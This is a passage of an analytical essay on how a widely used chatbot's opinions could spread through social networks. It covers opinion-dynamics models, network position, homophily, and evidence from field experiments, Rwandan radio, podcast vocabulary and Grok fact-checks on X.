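hᵢ = (1 − λ) [ (1 − β) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ + β ]

Suppose that everyone has the same weight, h. Each row of W sums to 1, so the average of h over the people i hears is simply h, whoever they are. The equation becomes

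h = (1 − λ) [ (1 − β) h + β ]

and solving it gives the earlier formula, (1 − λ)β / (λ + (1 − λ)β). The full set of equations has only one solution as long as λ or β is above zero, so this must be it. The earlier derivation covered the average opinion in networks with mutual and equal ties. This one covers every individual in any network, including one where a million people follow a single columnist.

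A random walk explains the result without algebra. Pick a person and trace back where their opinion came from, as in the aggregator model. At each person along the way, one of three things happens:

- With probability λ, the trail ends at that person's own starting opinion.
- With probability (1 − λ)β, it ends at the source.
- Otherwise it moves to someone that person listens to, with the odds set by W.

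The source weight is the chance that the trail ends at the source. When λ and β are the same for everyone, the route doesn't affect the source weight, because the odds are the same at every stop. For example, with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the trail has a 0.20 chance of ending at a starting opinion at each stop and a 0.08 chance of ending at the source, so the source weight is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29.

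The network still determines how much each person's starting opinion contributes to the other 71%. A columnist with a million followers will contribute much more than one of those followers.

### One adopter among five people

Network structure starts to affect the source's weight when attention to it is uneven. Suppose only one of five people uses a chatbot and gives it half of their social listening (β = 0.5), and everyone has λ = 0.2. In a star, the hub listens equally to the other four people, who listen only to the hub. In a ring, each person listens equally to two neighbours. The table gives the source's long-run weight.

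| | Adopter | The other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter is the hub of a star | 0.59 | 0.47 each | 0.49 |
| Adopter is on a ring | 0.51 | 0.28 for the two neighbours, 0.19 for the other two | 0.29 |
| Adopter is at the edge of a star | 0.47 | 0.18 for the hub, 0.15 for the other three | 0.22 |
| Everyone has β = 0.1, any network | – | – | 0.29 |

The total attention to the source is the same in every row, but its average weight is more than twice as high in the first row as in the third. The random walk shows why. A trail that starts at the edge of the star has an 80% chance of moving to the hub. If the hub is the adopter, the trail then has a 40% chance of going directly to the source. If the adopter is at the edge, a trail that reaches the hub has only a 20% chance of moving to the adopter, and from there it may end at the adopter's own starting opinion instead of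 the source.

Uneven stubbornness can change the source's influence just as much. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (Xu, Zhu and Guan, 2022) shows that it strongly affects both individual opinions and the overall one. Suppose all five people in the star have β = 0.1, but one never changes their mind (λ = 1) and the others are not stubborn at all (λ = 0), so the average stubbornness is still 0.2. If the person who never changes is at the edge, the source's average weight is 0.38. If that person is the hub, it is only 0.08, because the others mostly hear someone who ignores the source.

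### Does a well-connected person give a chatbot as much attention?

In the example, the adopter gives the chatbot half of their social listening wherever they are in the network. Half is a large share for the hub, who has four friends to listen to, while each person at the edge has one. If the chatbot counts as one more friend, the hub gives it a fifth of their social listening and a person at the edge gives it half.

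Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas make a similar assumption about stubbornness in *Opinion maximization in social networks*. In their version of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, a person's starting opinion has a fixed weight, which can equal that of one friend, so someone with many friends is less stubborn than someone with few. They found that when ties are mutual, the average opinion depends only on people's starting opinions, and adding ties can't change it. A person with more friends reaches more people but gives less weight to their own starting opinion, and the two effects cancel exactly.

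The next table compares the source's average weight in the star under these assumptions.

| | Adopter is the hub | Adopter is at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gets half of the adopter's social listening, λ = 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Chatbot counts as one more friend, λ = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Chatbot counts as one more friend, λ = 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Chatbot and starting opinion each count as one friend | 0.15 | 0.13 |

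The hub's advantage reverses in the third row and nearly disappears in the last. When people are very stubborn, little of the source's influence spreads beyond the adopter, so the source has the most influence when the adopter gives it a large share of their attention. This case is plausible, since the previous section calculated a monthly λ of 0.6 for persuasion that fades quickly.

*Resisting Influence* (2018) found the same reversal in a voter model in which people sometimes return to their original opinion on their own. Targeting the hubs is the best way to control the population's opinion when people seldom do this, but targeting the people with the fewest connections can be best when they do it often.

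### Where to place a fixed source

Several researchers have studied which people a source should act through to have the most influence. According to *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018), Yildiz and colleagues (2013) looked for the best places in the voter model to put people who never change their opinion. The answer also applies to models in which people average their neighbors' opinions, because a voter's probability of holding an opinion follows the DeGroot rule.

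*Message Passing Optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (Vassio, Fagnani and colleagues, 2013) gives each person in a network a score. In its model, some people always hold opinion 0, and everyone else averages the opinions around them. A person's score is the long-run average opinion if that person always held opinion 1. The person with the highest score is the best single choice for raising the average opinion.

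The most influential person is not always the one with the most connections. Suppose five people stand in a line. The person at the left end has an opinion fixed at 0, and the other four each listen equally to their immediate neighbours. The table shows the average long-run opinion of those four when one of them has an opinion fixed at 1.

| Person fixed at 1 | Average opinion of the four |
|---|---|
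| Next to the rival | 1.00 |
| Two places away | 0.88 |
| Three places away | 0.75 |
| At the far end | 0.63 |

The first three people each have two neighbours, but the one next to the rival is the best choice. The rival can then reach everyone further along only through someone whose opinion never changes. The position of existing sources can therefore matter more than the number of connections a person has.

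When there is no such bottleneck, the number of connections people have is a reasonable guide to whose opinion to fix. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) suggests that hubs, the few people with many connections, are generally good candidates in a network where many others have few. Part of the argument is that fixing a hub's opinion works faster, because many people are then directly connected to someone whose opinion is fixed.

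Choosing several people at once is harder. Gionis and colleagues proved that finding the best group of a given size is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. A simpler method starts with the best single person, then repeatedly adds whoever raises the total opinion most. It is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the highest possible total opinion.

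The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which arise because a trail that ends at one chosen person can't also end at another. Chatbot adoption has diminishing returns too. In the star with λ = 0.2, an adopter at the edge with β = 0.5 gives the source an average weight of 0.22 if nobody else uses the chatbot. If the hub already uses it with the same β, adding the edge adopter raises the average only from 0.49 to 0.54.

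In these studies, someone chooses the adopters. A company may try to recruit influential users, but most people presumably start using a chatbot for reasons unrelated to their place in a network. The results are therefore more useful for predicting how the source's weight will change as different kinds of people adopt it.

### When one group adopts and another does not

Adoption varies between groups as well as between individuals. Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups, and everyone has λ = 0.2. Members of one group use the chatbot with β = 0.2, and members of the other don't use it. The table varies what share of their attention to other people both groups give to their own members.

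| In-group listening | Weight in the adopting group | Weight in the other group | Average weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Homophily, which distorted the consensus in the aggregator model, has a modest effect on a constant source's average weight but a large effect on the gap between the groups' final opinions. In the rent-control example, both groups start at 0.40 and the source gives every user the same message, at 0.70. The groups' final average opinions differ by 0.03 with 50% in-group listening and by 0.08 with 90%.

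The average falls because some of the adopters' attention to the source becomes redundant. Time spent with the chatbot replaces time spent listening to other people, whose opinions already partly reflect the source. As in-group listening rises from 50% to 90%, the source's weight in the opinions adopters would otherwise hear rises from 0.29 to 0.37, so listening to the source directly changes what they hear by less.

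Age is one measured difference of this kind. The Reuters Institute survey in the previous section found that 17% of the youngest group used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Suppose that the young and the old form two equal groups, that users have β = 0.2 and that λ is still 0.2. Raising in-group listening from 50% to 90% leaves the source's average weight at about 0.08, but widens the gap between the groups from 0.02 to 0.05. At present levels of use, a survey of the whole population could miss an effect of network structure that a comparison of age groups would find.

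These results come from a formula, but homophily can also keep groups apart when opinions change in other ways. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) simulated debates among language models on networks with five levels of homophily. After each exchange, a model could accept the other's argument and move one step towards it on a seven-point scale, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it. The population converged more easily when homophily was low, while high homophily could preserve separate opinions.

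The choice of language model also changed the results substantially. The statement under debate was that a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, which is unlikely to divide people the way rent control does. The simulation had no common source. It supports the general claim that segregation slows the spread of opinions, but not the numbers in the table.

### When a listener's position stops mattering

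In the examples so far, people closer to an adopter end up with more of the source's opinion. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) shows when this difference becomes negligible. In its model, people meet at random, and each meeting moves one person's opinion part of the way to the other's. A few "stubborn agents", such as parties or media outlets, never change their opinions, while everyone else has no attachment to their starting opinion.

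If the stubborn agents disagree, opinions never settle. For example, if someone hears a source at 0 and a source at 1 equally often, and moves halfway toward the source each time, that person's opinion eventually becomes equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. But each person's average opinion over time does settle. By their Theorem 3, it equals the average of the stubborn agents' positions, each weighted by the chance that a random walk from that person ends at that agent.

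Two of their examples show how much the network can matter:

- **A star with two stubborn agents.** If one of them is the hub, everybody else ends up agreeing with the hub. If both are at the edge, everybody else averages halfway between them.
- **Two tight groups joined by one link.** Everyone listens equally to all the others in their group, and each group contains one stubborn agent. With 12 people in total, most people give the other group's agent a weight of 10%. With 1,000 people, they give it 0.2%, so the population divides almost completely.

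Their Theorem 4 covers networks in which a random walk's position soon depends very little on where it began. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time. If the mixing time is much shorter than the time a walk usually takes to reach a stubborn agent, the walk has nearly the same chance of ending at a given stubborn agent wherever it began. Nearly all listeners therefore have about the same average opinion over time, whatever their position in the network, but the positions of the stubborn agents still help determine that average.

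The theorem applies to several kinds of large network, including random networks and networks where a few people have very many links. In simulations of the second kind with 100, 500 and 2,000 people and two opposed stubborn agents, average opinions clustered more closely around one value as the network grew. This happened faster when the stubborn agents were among the least connected people than when they were among the most connected.

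A popular chatbot doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. For most of these networks, the number of links to stubborn agents must be small compared with n/log n, where n is the population. In a population of a million, n/log n is about 72,000, but ChatGPT has 440,000 links if 44% of people use it. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, people's own starting opinions also end many of the walks. With λ = 0.2, a walk visits at most five people on average, which in a large population is probably too few for its position to become nearly independent of where it began.

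A source therefore influences everyone about equally when everyone gives it the same attention, or when it has very few direct listeners in a well-mixed population that isn't stubborn. A chatbot that about half the population uses meets neither condition, so a person's place in the network probably affects how much the chatbot influences them.

### One zealot on a grid

The random walk also explains a well-known result about a single committed person. *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (Mobilia, 2003) studies the voter model on an infinite line, a two-dimensional grid and a three-dimensional grid. One voter, the zealot, copies neighbours like everyone else but also tends to return to a favoured opinion.

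On the line and the flat grid, every voter eventually adopts the zealot's opinion. On the three-dimensional grid, the zealot's influence is inversely proportional to distance. In one of Mobilia's examples, voters start out evenly split, and a voter about three steps from the zealot ends up with only a 51.7% chance of holding the zealot's opinion. The results differ because a random walk on a line or a flat grid is certain to reach the zealot eventually, while one in three dimensions may never reach it.

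A zealot's opinion can take an extremely long time to spread. On the flat grid, Mobilia's formula implies that a voter ten steps away would need on the order of 10²⁰ rounds to reach a 95% chance of holding the zealot's opinion. Converting everyone also requires that no zealot hold the opposite opinion. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) found that a small number of zealots on both sides is enough to prevent consensus, and that the fraction of zealots needed to keep opinion near an even split shrinks as the population grows. The zealots' positions also matter. When two opposed zealots were next to each other on a flat grid, the population was most often close to unanimous, on one side or the other.

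A chatbot differs greatly from a zealot at one point on a grid because it speaks directly to millions of people across the network. Mobilia's result is more relevant to a single committed user who reaches only their neighbours. It also shows that a claim like "one person can convert everyone" may depend entirely on the network's structure.

### Whether the crowd gets the right answer

On a factual question, such as how rent control affects rents, the accuracy of people's combined opinion matters as well as how far it moves. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), Golub and Jackson modeled people who each start with an independent, imperfect estimate and then repeatedly average what they hear. As the population grows, everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero.

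Suppose everyone divides their attention equally among the people they hear, including themselves. By the earlier rule of thumb, the hub of a star network with n people has an influence of n/(3n − 2). That is 38% for five people and still 33% for a million, so the hub's error never averages out. In a ring of a million people, each person has a millionth of the influence, so the errors nearly cancel.

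Golub and Jackson also found that accuracy is unrelated to how quickly people agree. People in a large star network agree within a few rounds but can be badly wrong, while those in a large ring take an enormous number of rounds and end up almost exactly right. Prominent groups can make the consensus inaccurate, just as a single hub can. Mossel and Tamuz prove that, on yes-or-no questions, a group of a given size is most likely to be right when everyone has equal influence.

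A constant source's influence doesn't shrink as the population grows. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, its weight is 0.29 in both a village and a country of 300 million. If its position is 0.1 too high, it adds about 0.03 to the final average in either place. The source has the same weight when it is right. If people's own estimates share a bias, which Golub and Jackson's theorem assumes they don't, an accurate chatbot could bring the population closer to the truth than people would get without it.

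Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested the effect of centralisation in an experiment published in 2017. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports that decentralised groups in the experiment became more accurate over time. Centralised groups, in which central individuals had a disproportionate effect on the collective estimate, were more likely to become less accurate.

The second finding fits Golub and Jackson's theorem, but simple averaging can't explain the first. If everyone is equally influential and equally stubborn, exchanging estimates doesn't change the group's average. For the average to improve, people with better estimates must have had more influence, perhaps because they changed their answers less. Uneven stubbornness can therefore make a group's average either more or less accurate.

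*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that some studies found large benefits from exchanging estimates, while others found bias and herding. It argues that the outcome depends partly on how people's first estimates are distributed. The central participants in these experiments had no special knowledge, whereas a chatbot may be much better informed than its users. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the danger of depending on one source than about how often that source would be wrong.

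### What is known about real networks

Researchers know a fair amount about the general shape of social networks. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues mention three common features: a few people have very many links while most have few, two friends of the same person are often friends with each other, and short chains connect most people. Researchers can also use records of online links, such as the Twitter follower network in the simulation of AI editing.

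How evenly a source's influence spreads depends at least as much on the number of links between groups as on short chains and mutual friends. Two tight groups joined by one link have short chains and many mutual friends, but an opinion takes a very long time to pass between them. The number of links may differ between age, political and language groups. Online records show who follows whom, but not how much attention a follower gives, and they leave out conversations at home or at work.

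The largest gap in the evidence is where chatbot users are in the network. The surveys described earlier report users' age, politics and frequency of use, but not how many people listen to those users. The Twitter simulation chose its adopters at random, so it couldn't show what would happen if people with large followings adopted first.

A simple approximation shows what researchers would need to measure. Let cᵢ be person i's influence, the share of the population's final average opinion that traces back to person i's starting opinion when there is no source. If everyone has the same λ and β is small, the source's average weight is about

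source weight ≈ [ (1 − λ)/λ ] Σᵢ cᵢ βᵢ

In the five-person star with λ = 0.2, c is 0.47 for the hub and 0.13 for each of the others. A survey that weights everyone equally, at 0.20 each, would underestimate the source's effect if the hub were the only user and overestimate it if one of the others were.

The same correction applies to a whole country. Suppose 49% of adults use a chatbot, all with the same small β, but they account for only 40% of the influence because their friends listen to them less than average. The source's weight would then be almost a fifth lower than the value calculated from the 49%. If they accounted for 60% of the influence, it would be more than a fifth higher. Researchers could estimate the users' share of influence by asking people in surveys whose opinions they value on a subject and whether those people use a chatbot.

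## Whether the influence passes to people who do not use the chatbot

In the averaging models, a chatbot influences people who never use it because its users repeat what they have come to believe. The amplification calculated earlier depends on this retelling, and in the models, people always express their full current opinion. In reality, someone who changes their view of rent control after asking a chatbot may never tell anyone.

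Let q be the share of a person's change of opinion that shows in what they say to others. Someone who started at x(0) and is now at x then sounds like a person at x(0) + q(x − x(0)). If ties are mutual and equal, everyone has the same λ and β, and people give no weight to their own current view, the earlier formula becomes

amplification = 1 / [ 1 − q(1 − λ)(1 − β) ]

With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, amplification is 2.7 if people pass on everything, 1.5 if they pass on half and 1 if they pass on nothing.

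Non-users are even more sensitive to q. The table shows the source's long-run weight in each group when half the population uses a chatbot with β = 0.2, λ is 0.2 for everyone, and people listen equally to users and non-users.

| Share of the change that people pass on, q | Weight among users | Weight among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

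Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 cuts the weight of the chatbot's view by about 40% among users and by almost 80% among non-users. The drop is larger among non-users because the view reaches them only after someone retells it at least once, and each retelling multiplies its weight by q.

### The two-step flow

Media researchers have long thought that broadcasters also depend on people repeating their messages. In the two-step flow, a message first reaches people who follow the media closely, who then pass it on to people who follow the media less. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) cites Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues (1944) and Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld (1955) as the source of the idea that media effects spread through social contact.

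Chatbot users could be well placed to pass its influence on. The Reuters Institute found that people who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely, so they may be the people whom friends ask about a ballot measure. But a television bulletin gives viewers a reason to talk, because they can assume that their colleagues saw the same item. A chatbot user doesn't know whether anyone else asked about the same topic or what answer they got.

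### The same drama in private and in public

Private delivery should matter most when people's choices depend on what others will do, as in Chwe's example of the march. Social norms can work the same way. Hager, Kazakbaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* that people who are told privately that most of their neighbours reject a norm may not change their behaviour, because they may think their neighbours still believe the norm has support.

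A 2013 field experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico, compared private and public delivery of one message. The message was a 57-minute audio drama against violence towards women, made with local partners and UNESCO. The town hall's loudspeaker played it once, but hills kept the sound from reaching part of the town. This created four groups:

- Some households outside the loudspeaker's range, chosen at random, got the drama on a CD. Staff hinted that no other household had it.
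- The other households outside the range got nothing.
- Some households within range, also chosen at random, received an invitation to listen together in a cafeteria next to the town hall.
- The other households within range could hear the loudspeaker from home.

Interviewers surveyed 340 people over the next few days. Compared with people in the CD group, those invited to the meeting were 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a women's support group and 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife. Their belief that the community saw such violence as a serious problem was 0.65 standard deviations stronger. The CD had no detectable effect, although every household that got one reported listening to it.

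The public broadcast also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. They may have learned from it both that their neighbours objected to violence and that violence was common.

Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the meeting, though others could hear the drama from home. People may have discussed it afterwards, so the experiment can't separate the effect of common knowledge from that of ordinary conversation. The public and private groups lived in different parts of town, and where they lived was not random, although households in the two areas were similar on the characteristics checked. The experiment probably exaggerates how isolated a chatbot's audience is, because the CD listeners had reason to think no one else was listening, while a chatbot user knows that millions of others use it.

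### When common knowledge stops people talking

A second experiment suggests that delivering information privately can make people talk more. *When Less Is More* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 200 villages in the Indian state of Odisha in December 2016. Six weeks earlier, the government had cancelled all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86% of India's currency by value. It then changed the rules more than fifty times in seven weeks, and many villagers were confused.

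The researchers delivered pamphlets about the rules either to every household in a village or to only five people, called seeds. In some villages they also made public who had received them. Three days later, they asked people how many others they had discussed the subject with, and tested what they knew.

They also offered each person a choice between an old 500-rupee note immediately and a promise of 200 rupees, in cash or lentils, a few days later. Banks still accepted deposits of the old notes, so anyone who understood the rules should have taken the 500.

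| Change in delivery | Conversations | Knowledge score | Chose the 500-rupee note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seeds: make it public who was told | +103% | +5.6% | +81% |
| Every household: make it public who was told | −63% | −3.8% | −48% |
| Not public: tell everyone instead of five seeds | +113% | +4.9% | +114% |
| Public: tell everyone instead of five seeds | −61% | −3.1% | −38.5% |

Telling everyone was better than telling five people, but only if villagers didn't know everyone had been told. The differences in conversations are all statistically significant at the 5% level, but three of the four differences in knowledge and the last figure in the table are not.

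Banerjee and colleagues think embarrassment explains the pattern. If everyone knows that every household got a pamphlet, asking a neighbour about it suggests that you didn't understand it, whereas if only five people got one, asking them is normal. Two results support this explanation. Publicity reduced conversations more when the pamphlet had two facts than when it had 24, perhaps because failing to understand a short message is more embarrassing, though this difference was marginally significant. Publicity also reduced conversations more among people likely to know the rules well, who had more of a reputation to lose.

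These results are compatible with the Mexican ones. The Mexican drama concerned a norm, where it helps to know what others think, whereas the Indian pamphlets contained facts, which are useful whatever the neighbours know.

A chatbot that gives millions of people the same facts in private is most like the pamphlets that went to every household without publicity. Villages that received those pamphlets had about as many conversations as villages with five publicly known seeds, so privacy alone doesn't necessarily make q low. But the villagers all needed the same information in the same week, and a pamphlet couldn't answer their questions. People can question a chatbot without embarrassment in front of a neighbour, so those who would otherwise have asked a friend may ask the chatbot instead. That would raise β and leave them with fewer occasions to pass anything on.

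### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

The Rwandan genocide is a disputed case of a broadcaster's influence spreading beyond its audience. From April to July 1994, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had set up the year before, called for the killing of Tutsis and made it clear that the government would not punish it.

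Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with better and worse reception of the radio station RTLM. Rwanda is very hilly, so reception depended largely on the terrain between a village and a transmitter. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people later prosecuted in each village. In total, about 77,000 people were prosecuted for militia violence and 432,000 for less organised violence by individuals. He estimated that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, roughly 10% of the total.

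For militia violence, the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Reception within a village accounted for about 6,000 additional participants, and reception in neighbouring villages for about 16,000. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spillover for violence by individuals, which accounts for the remaining 29,000 or so. He suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited people face to face in nearby villages. This is a two-step flow, but it ran through an organisation with members in many villages.

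*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. About 34% of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population had reception. People in the region often carried radios to the fields or listened in bars and at other people's houses, so someone from a village without a signal may still have heard the station.

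Danning also removed reception from the statistical model and tested how well it predicted violence in villages that were not used to fit it. Given two villages, the full model correctly picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the model without reception. He adds that Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no significant link between reception and killing when she grouped the villages into larger districts.

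The prediction test is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that a typical difference in reception changes participation by 12% to 13%. If other causes made participation vary much more than that, a real effect of this size would rarely change which of two villages had higher participation.

Danning's other explanation for the spillover matters more here. RTLM sometimes named victims and said where to find them, and the courts prosecuted people where they had committed the crime. Militia members who heard a broadcast at home and travelled to the next village to kill someone would count as participants in that village. Part of the spillover would then come from listeners who travelled, not from people they had persuaded. This would also explain why the spillover appeared only for the militias.

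People did retell what they heard on RTLM, though the interviews can't show how much violence this caused. Danning cites interviews with 100 perpetrators, many of whom had not listened to RTLM but had heard its messages from others. In another case, a militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then came down and told people what he had heard. Both sides of the dispute therefore accept that personal contact mattered, but they disagree about how much of the violence began with the radio.

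An ordinary chatbot has no militia to spread its message and no government backing. If the spillover was real, it depended on listeners who tried to recruit others, and few people do that after asking a chatbot about a policy such as rent control.

### Words that ChatGPT favours

The best evidence that chatbots influence how people talk to one another concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, especially "delve", far more often than people do. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for such words in unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's text. Their current data cover 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026.

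The study compared each word with a mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT came out. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted from the comparison words (95% interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts had a slight decline. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

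A separate experiment tested whether talking to a chatbot can cause such changes. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

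*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trend at machine-learning conferences. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common in both paper abstracts and talks.

But this is weak evidence about beliefs. The experiment shows that people can pick up a word without noticing, but opinions on familiar political issues probably don't change as easily. Saying "delve" instead of "explore" doesn't commit a speaker to any view, and few people have a reason to resist it. Changing one's mind about rent control may conflict with one's interests, politics or friends' opinions.

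The podcasts also don't show that the words reached non-users. Nobody recorded which speakers used ChatGPT, so the whole increase could come from its users. Yakura and colleagues argue that the influence can travel further. They simulated a voter model in which one speaker always used the favoured word, and found that a well-connected speaker spread it to people with no direct contact. The voter model assumes that people copy one another, so the simulation can't measure how much copying actually occurs.

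Later use of "delve" doesn't fit the averaging rule with a constant source. It peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. Under that rule, people might stop moving towards the source, but they would never end up further from it than they started. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI. When editing text, OpenAI's newer models also began to use it less than human writers do, so the fall may partly reflect speakers following the chatbot again. If speakers did avoid the word, and opinions behaved in the same way, people who recognised a friend's view as a chatbot's might move away from it.

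### Grok's public replies

On X, anyone can tag Grok in a thread and ask whether a post is true. Everyone who opens the thread can read the answer, so it can reach people who did not ask, without anyone having to repeat it. Matthews describes Grok as a built-in way to settle debates between users.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Grok's median reply had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. About 80% of the requests were replies within existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to see them. The paper concludes that Grok may work more as a private resource than a public one.

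That conclusion may understate Grok's reach among people who did not ask. Half the replies had at least 44 views each, so the whole sample had at least 3.7 million views, an average of at least 22 per question. Some of those views came from the person who asked, and a view doesn't mean that someone read the reply, but people who did not ask probably saw the answers more often than people who did. Each answer reached a much smaller audience than a television bulletin, and readers had little sign that anyone else had seen it.

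In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found that seeing a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity, another chatbot on X. The paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, also counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from the two chatbots over about eight months.

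The experiment shows that reading a chatbot's public answer can change a person's mind. It also suggests that a single β won't describe everyone who reads Grok's replies. A friend who repeats the answer without saying where it came from might not provoke the partisan reaction.

*@Grok Is This True?* also reports that when both chatbots had rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the post true and the other called it false. The verdict a reader sees therefore depends partly on which chatbot someone else in the thread asked.

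Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 47,899 requests for Grok to check posts, made in January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% to be true. Wack and Warren also asked 1,000 American adults how often they thought Grok answered "true", and the median answer was between 45% and 54%. People thus have a fairly accurate idea of how Grok answers in general, but this is far from the common knowledge of a particular answer that they would need to act on it together.

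### Notes that everyone sees

Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, is closer to a broadcast. A displayed note appears under the post, so everyone who reads the post can see the same text and knows that others can too. But Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about, and Grok had given about thirty answers for every post with one.

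AI now also writes some of these notes. According to the publication Indicator, AI contributors' share of the notes that raters judged helpful rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker evaluated AI-written notes submitted to the live platform. But X displays a note only if human raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The notes don't meet the condition of independence, because the AI's audience decides whether anyone else sees them.

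Grok could also affect people who never read its replies, by reducing how many corrections humans write. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that the numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their earlier trends in the three months after Grok's launch. But Bobek and colleagues compared individual posts and found that those with more requests to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note. The two findings are compatible if volunteers lost interest in the whole system and not just in the posts that Grok had already answered.

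### What happens to users' friends and relatives

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether talking to a chatbot changes the beliefs of the user's friends or relatives. The closest evidence concerns strangers. Röttger and colleagues measured how far AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions, and the fact-checking experiment showed people answers they had not asked for. In both cases the researchers supplied the text, so neither study measured how often users pass on what a chatbot tells them.

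Such a study would be difficult because the expected effect is small. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved people by about 12 points out of 100. Suppose a friend with λ = 0.2 gives that person a tenth of the weight they place on other people's opinions, and the person passes on the whole change. The friend would then move by 0.8 × 0.1 × 12, or about 1 point, in one step. If opinions typically vary by 30 points from person to person, researchers would need about 14,000 friends in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring each friend's opinion beforehand would reduce that number.

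Assigning whole communities, as Banerjee and colleagues did, would be easier. If half the people a non-user listens to had the conversation, the expected shift would be nearly 5 points. Researchers could also ask non-users whether anyone had raised the subject with them, and whether that person had mentioned a chatbot. They could then estimate how often users pass on an answer, and whether people discount it when they know it came from a chatbot.
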